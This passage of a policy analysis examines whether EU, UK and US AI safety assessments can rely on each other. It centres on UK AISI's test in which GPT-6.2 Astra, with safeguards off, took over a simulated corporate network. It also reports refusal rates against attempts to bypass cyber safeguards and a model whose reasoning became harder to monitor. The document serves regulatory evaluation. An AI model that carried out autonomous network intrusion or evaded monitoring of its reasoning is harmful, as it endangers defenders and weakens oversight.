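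Friction probably does more to prevent new arrangements than to disrupt existing ones. The 2024 dialogue needed ministers' backing, and someone in Washington would have to sign any successor. An acting director with two White House managers has little to gain from an agreement that critics could present as helping Brussels regulate American companies. Officials could block such an agreement without being ordered to, just by not working on it. That would be hard to observe, and it would look much like the neglect of the cybersecurity agreement that both governments say they want.

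Most of the leading American developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, while Washington and Brussels were still working out their trade deal. Meta is the main exception, though the Act still binds it. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered at least some of the AI Office's questions about the summer's break-ins, and both have given ENISA models to test. There are no reports that the White House has asked a developer to ignore a European request for information, although it did ask two of them to keep models from a British ally.

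The friction does not appear to have stopped companies from complying, but the AI Office has so far asked them only for information. Answering such a request takes a developer's lawyers some time and rarely makes news in Washington. A demand for Heron's weights, or a large fine, would give the developer a much stronger reason to ask its own government for help.

That test may come soon. If the Commission opens the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg described in December, the administration will have to decide whether to treat them as a safety matter or as another trade barrier. If a developer began citing American objections when it declined a European demand, that would be the clearest evidence yet that politics was hindering recognition.

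## Could either side use the other's assessment if it had it?

Even if no American official objected and UK AISI and CAISI sent the AI Office every report it wanted, the Office would still have to work out what the law lets it do with them. It could read them all and use most as evidence, but no foreign test has the legal force of the Office's own evaluation. A European assessment would have even less legal effect in the UK or the US, because neither government licenses models.

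### What the AI Act lets a foreign test do

The Act does not mention foreign government testers of general-purpose models. Their work can still count as evidence, since EU courts usually judge the Commission's evidence by its reliability, whatever its source. An official could use a UK AISI report to draft a request for information under Article 91. The Scientific Panel could cite it in a formal alert under Article 90, which requires the panel to give facts and reasons but not to run tests itself. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk, includes evaluations of the model's capabilities and does not say who must carry them out.

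Article 93 is stricter, because the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious concern. If UK AISI found that Heron could take over a well-defended network, the Office would have to do its own evaluation of Heron before demanding stronger safeguards on that ground. The Act does not specify how much new testing this requires. The Office might argue that it is enough to check UK AISI's logs and repeat a few runs, while Heron's developer would probably insist on a full evaluation.

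The Commission could try to avoid the duplication by appointing UK AISI under Article 92(2), which lets it use independent experts. But those experts must be independent of any AI developer, and the July regulation requires the Commission to consider their recent contracts with developers. UK AISI gets access to models through agreements with the same companies. These agreements are very different from consultancy contracts, and the regulation does not treat every contract as disqualifying, but a developer that disliked the appointment could make the obvious objection that they compromise UK AISI's independence.

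The Act provides for acceptance in law, the strongest degree of recognition, but not for general-purpose models. Under Article 39, a body outside the EU can help certify high-risk AI systems if its country has an agreement with the EU. General-purpose models need no certificate, so a foreign body has nothing to issue. Their developers assess them, and the AI Office supervises the developers. A British test could replace the Office's own evaluation only if lawmakers amended the Act or negotiators wrote a new kind of agreement.

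### The outside evaluator that the Code requires

A foreign test is more likely to count under the Code of Practice. Appendix 3.5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess a model for each systemic risk. A signatory is exempt if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for an evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable.

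The first draft of the Code gave the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples of independent testers, as The Decoder reported. Appendix 3.5 of the final text names no testers, has no rule on nationality and does not mention government institutes.

UK AISI seems to qualify as an independent evaluator. An evaluator must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, handle information securely and, where necessary, promise to protect commercial secrets. The glossary defines an independent evaluator as a natural or legal person with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. UK AISI is part of a ministry and not a legal person in its own right, but the ministry can make agreements on its behalf. The institute also depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model, but so does every outside evaluator, so the definition is unlikely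 to count this as dependence.

CAISI also meets the definition, even though it has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation. The definition requires independence from the developer but not from a government.

A qualified evaluator must also test the model thoroughly enough. The Code requires rigorous methods, serious efforts to bring out the model's full ability, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, as an example rather than a minimum. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI ran that test on OpenAI's model from 10 to 13 November 2026. The institute may have had the model for longer to run other tests. Still, a developer that offered this test alone as its outside evaluation would have to explain why four days were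 enough. It would also need someone to evaluate the other systemic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

Other parts of the Code give foreign findings a role even if the foreign body is not the signatory's official evaluator:

| Provision | What it asks of the signatory | What it could mean for a British or American finding |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.1 | Consider information from initiatives the AI Office has endorsed, such as the international network of institutes | The Office could make signatories take account of the network's findings |
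| Measure 7.2 | Explain whether outside input influenced the decision to release | The Office could learn that a government's test or request had changed a launch |
| Measure 7.3 | Describe the access given to outside evaluators, or have them tell the AI Office directly | UK AISI could report to the Office on how it tested |
| Measure 7.6 | Update the Model Report if the case for the model's safety weakens materially | A new foreign result could oblige the company to revise its report |

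Measure 2.1 is the closest the Code comes to recognising the institutes' work. UK AISI and CAISI both belong to the network, but the measure covers only information that the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose, and the Code does not explain how the Office would endorse it. Even with an endorsement, the company would only have to consider the finding when identifying its model's risks, and could still disagree with it.

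The Code's legal weight is also limited. Martino Lena describes signing it as creating a "presumption of compliance", but under the European Commission's text, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer has met its duties. A UK AISI test can therefore satisfy one of the Code's requirements without settling whether the developer has met those duties. Meta, which did not sign, could offer a British evaluation as part of its proof of compliance. The Commission would have to assess it, but would not have to find it sufficient.

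### What a European assessment could do in Britain and America

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. UK AISI does not license models, but it could use a European finding to decide what to test. If the AI Office found that Heron's filters failed in Hungarian or Greek, UK AISI could check whether attackers in Britain could exploit the same weakness.

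The American executive order of 2 June 2026 creates a more formal but still voluntary process. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks, and the government gets time to review a model before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the assessments may build on evaluations CAISI has already done.

This last provision is a form of reliance between American agencies, and no published account of the process extends it to European tests. A European team could not replace the classified benchmark anyway, because it would not know the questions. At most, a good European assessment could give American reviewers a reason to look at something, or perhaps help a company argue for a shorter review.

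Six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls".

At least four of the six (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) have also signed the Code's safety chapter, so each should have a Model Report for any systemic-risk model it has recently released in the EU. An auditor could save time by starting from that report. Nobody has said publicly whether auditors may rely on it, or what they should do if the AI Office has found it inadequate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the AI Office would struggle to judge an auditor's work without some common standard.

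The AI Office may get information from these audits more easily than the auditors can get the AI Office's findings. The Code requires signatories to attach outside security reviews to their Model Reports, as far as confidentiality allows. If an auditor hired under the accord examines how well a company protects its model from theft, the AI Office may get the result. But an audit of management controls would not count as the outside evaluation in Appendix 3.5, which requires someone to test the model.

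American states have binding rules. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. CMS consider these duties similar in nature to the AI Act's, though the Code is much more detailed. They also note that SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law lets a state agency accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's. It has no such provision for European rules, so a developer that has reported an incident to the AI Office must still report it in California if the state's law covers it.

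A company can nevertheless do much of the work once. For its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample policy for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. A Californian official reading such a policy would see European requirements even if California had not recognised the EU's assessment. State-level recognition might not last, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

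### GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest network

A recent British result shows how much an AI Office official could learn from a foreign test. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

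GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. In April, the best model had succeeded in only three of ten attempts on an easier network, according to the AI Security Institute.

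A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve of twelve independent runs about one time in twenty, so a perfect score does not prove that a model always succeeds. An official could reasonably assume that the real rate under these conditions is at least 78%, which is enough to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out a long and difficult attack without human help.

The results depend on the test conditions, however. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than UK AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for an attack. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. In the next version, UK AISI plans to run separate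 tests for models that start outside the network and models that start with a foothold.

The biggest gap for a product regulator is that UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It also tested a pre-launch version. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cyber requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

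| Question for the AI Office | What the British report shows | What the Office would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model take over a well-defended network? | Yes, from an unintended head start | Runs that begin outside the network |
| Would defenders notice and stop it? | Nothing, because there were no active defenders | A test with a security team |
| Would the version on sale help an attacker do this? | Nothing, because the safeguards were off | A test of the released version |
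| Who in the EU can use a more permissive version? | Nothing | OpenAI's rules and records on access |
| Did OpenAI judge the danger correctly? | The result supports its own "Critical" rating | The Model Report and OpenAI's test records |

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests in the company's own set of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An official could not conclude from the 91.5% figure that about 8.5% of attacks would succeed, because it is for an older version than the one now on sale and it counts individual requests, while a real attack might need hundreds of them. An attacker can also rephrase a refused request, and OpenAI can close the attacker's account.

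Another outside evaluation had less dramatic results. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest "elite" level. This doesn't contradict UK AISI's findings, since the two tests used different targets, but it shows why the AI Office shouldn't treat success on one network as a general measure of hacking skill.

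UK AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better test might bring out more ability. The result is a floor for what the model can do, but not for the danger from the product, which safeguards and alert defenders could make much smaller.

### What a model can do and what its developer owes

UK AISI and CAISI mostly measure what a model can do. CAISI's then director, quoted by NIST, described the field as "measurement science". The AI Office has to decide whether a developer has met its legal duties, and a developer can meet them even if its model is dangerous. If Heron can break into any network, its developer may still have complied, provided it predicted this, limited access and reported it honestly. But the developer has probably broken Article 55 if it never ran a hacking test, even if Heron fails every one that others run.

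Capability results can still be strong evidence about compliance. The Code requires signatories to use the best available techniques to bring out a model's abilities. If Heron's developer reported no successes on a network like UK AISI's, and UK AISI recorded twelve successes in twelve attempts, the most likely explanation would be that the developer had tested badly. The difference between the two results would be more useful to the AI Office than either result alone.

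In the Astra case there is no such difference, because OpenAI had already rated both versions "Critical" for cyber risk. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's own policy, but the Code requires signatories that sort risks into tiers to define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI may have added a higher tier in the framework it gives the AI Office. If it has not, a British measurement of hacking skill would help show that OpenAI is not fully complying with the Code.

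Tests of safeguards are even more relevant to the regulator's question. UK AISI has spent months attacking OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and the Code requires developers to check that their safeguards work under attack. A British report that testers got past the safeguards on the released version of Heron after an hour would be direct evidence that those safeguards were inadequate. The AI Office would learn more about the product from that report than from another perfect score on a test run with the safeguards off.

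Testing cannot settle every decision a regulator faces. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's underlying good behaviour as the main safeguard and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. A tester could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but deciding whether that loss was acceptable requires a judgement about risk, and EU law leaves the final review of that judgement to the Commission and the courts.

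Because the two assessments answer different questions, a UK AISI report cannot replace a decision on compliance, but this difference does not prevent the AI Office from relying on the report when it makes that decision. A developer could fairly object if the Office treated a test without safeguards as a test of its product. OpenAI has already said that the settings of earlier outside cyber tests, including UK AISI's, did not reflect ordinary use. The Office can meet that objection by using the British result only as evidence of what the model can do and testing the safeguards itself.

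### Guidance and test cases

The AI Office could resolve much of the uncertainty with a few pages of guidance. The most useful point to clarify is whether a government institute counts as an independent evaluator under Appendix 3.5. The Office could also list what a foreign report must contain before it can be relied on: the exact version tested, which safeguards were on, what access the model started with, and how many runs failed or did not finish. Most of this information is already public for Zero Energy.

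The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Office to publish guidance continuously and suggested reviewing the Code about every two years. The first review would then fall in summer 2027 and could settle how the Office endorses findings from the international network.

The Office could also borrow the test instead of the result. The test network, Zero Energy, took five months to build, but twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000 in model use. If UK AISI lent the Office a copy, the Office could run its own evaluation under Article 92, with safeguards on and then off. The evidence would be the Office's own, so nobody would have to decide whether a British test can replace a European one. UK AISI might refuse, because a network loses its value if developers learn how it works, but lending a copy would be less risky than handing over a full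 record of the attacks.

The remaining questions need an actual dispute to settle them. If a developer named UK AISI as its only outside evaluator for cyber risk, the AI Office would have to accept or reject the Model Report. A harder case would be one where the Office demanded stronger safeguards after checking a British report and repeating only a few test runs. The developer could then ask the EU courts whether that was an evaluation "in accordance with Article 92". In the United States, the control standards due in January could specify whether an auditor may rely on a Model Report written for the AI Office.
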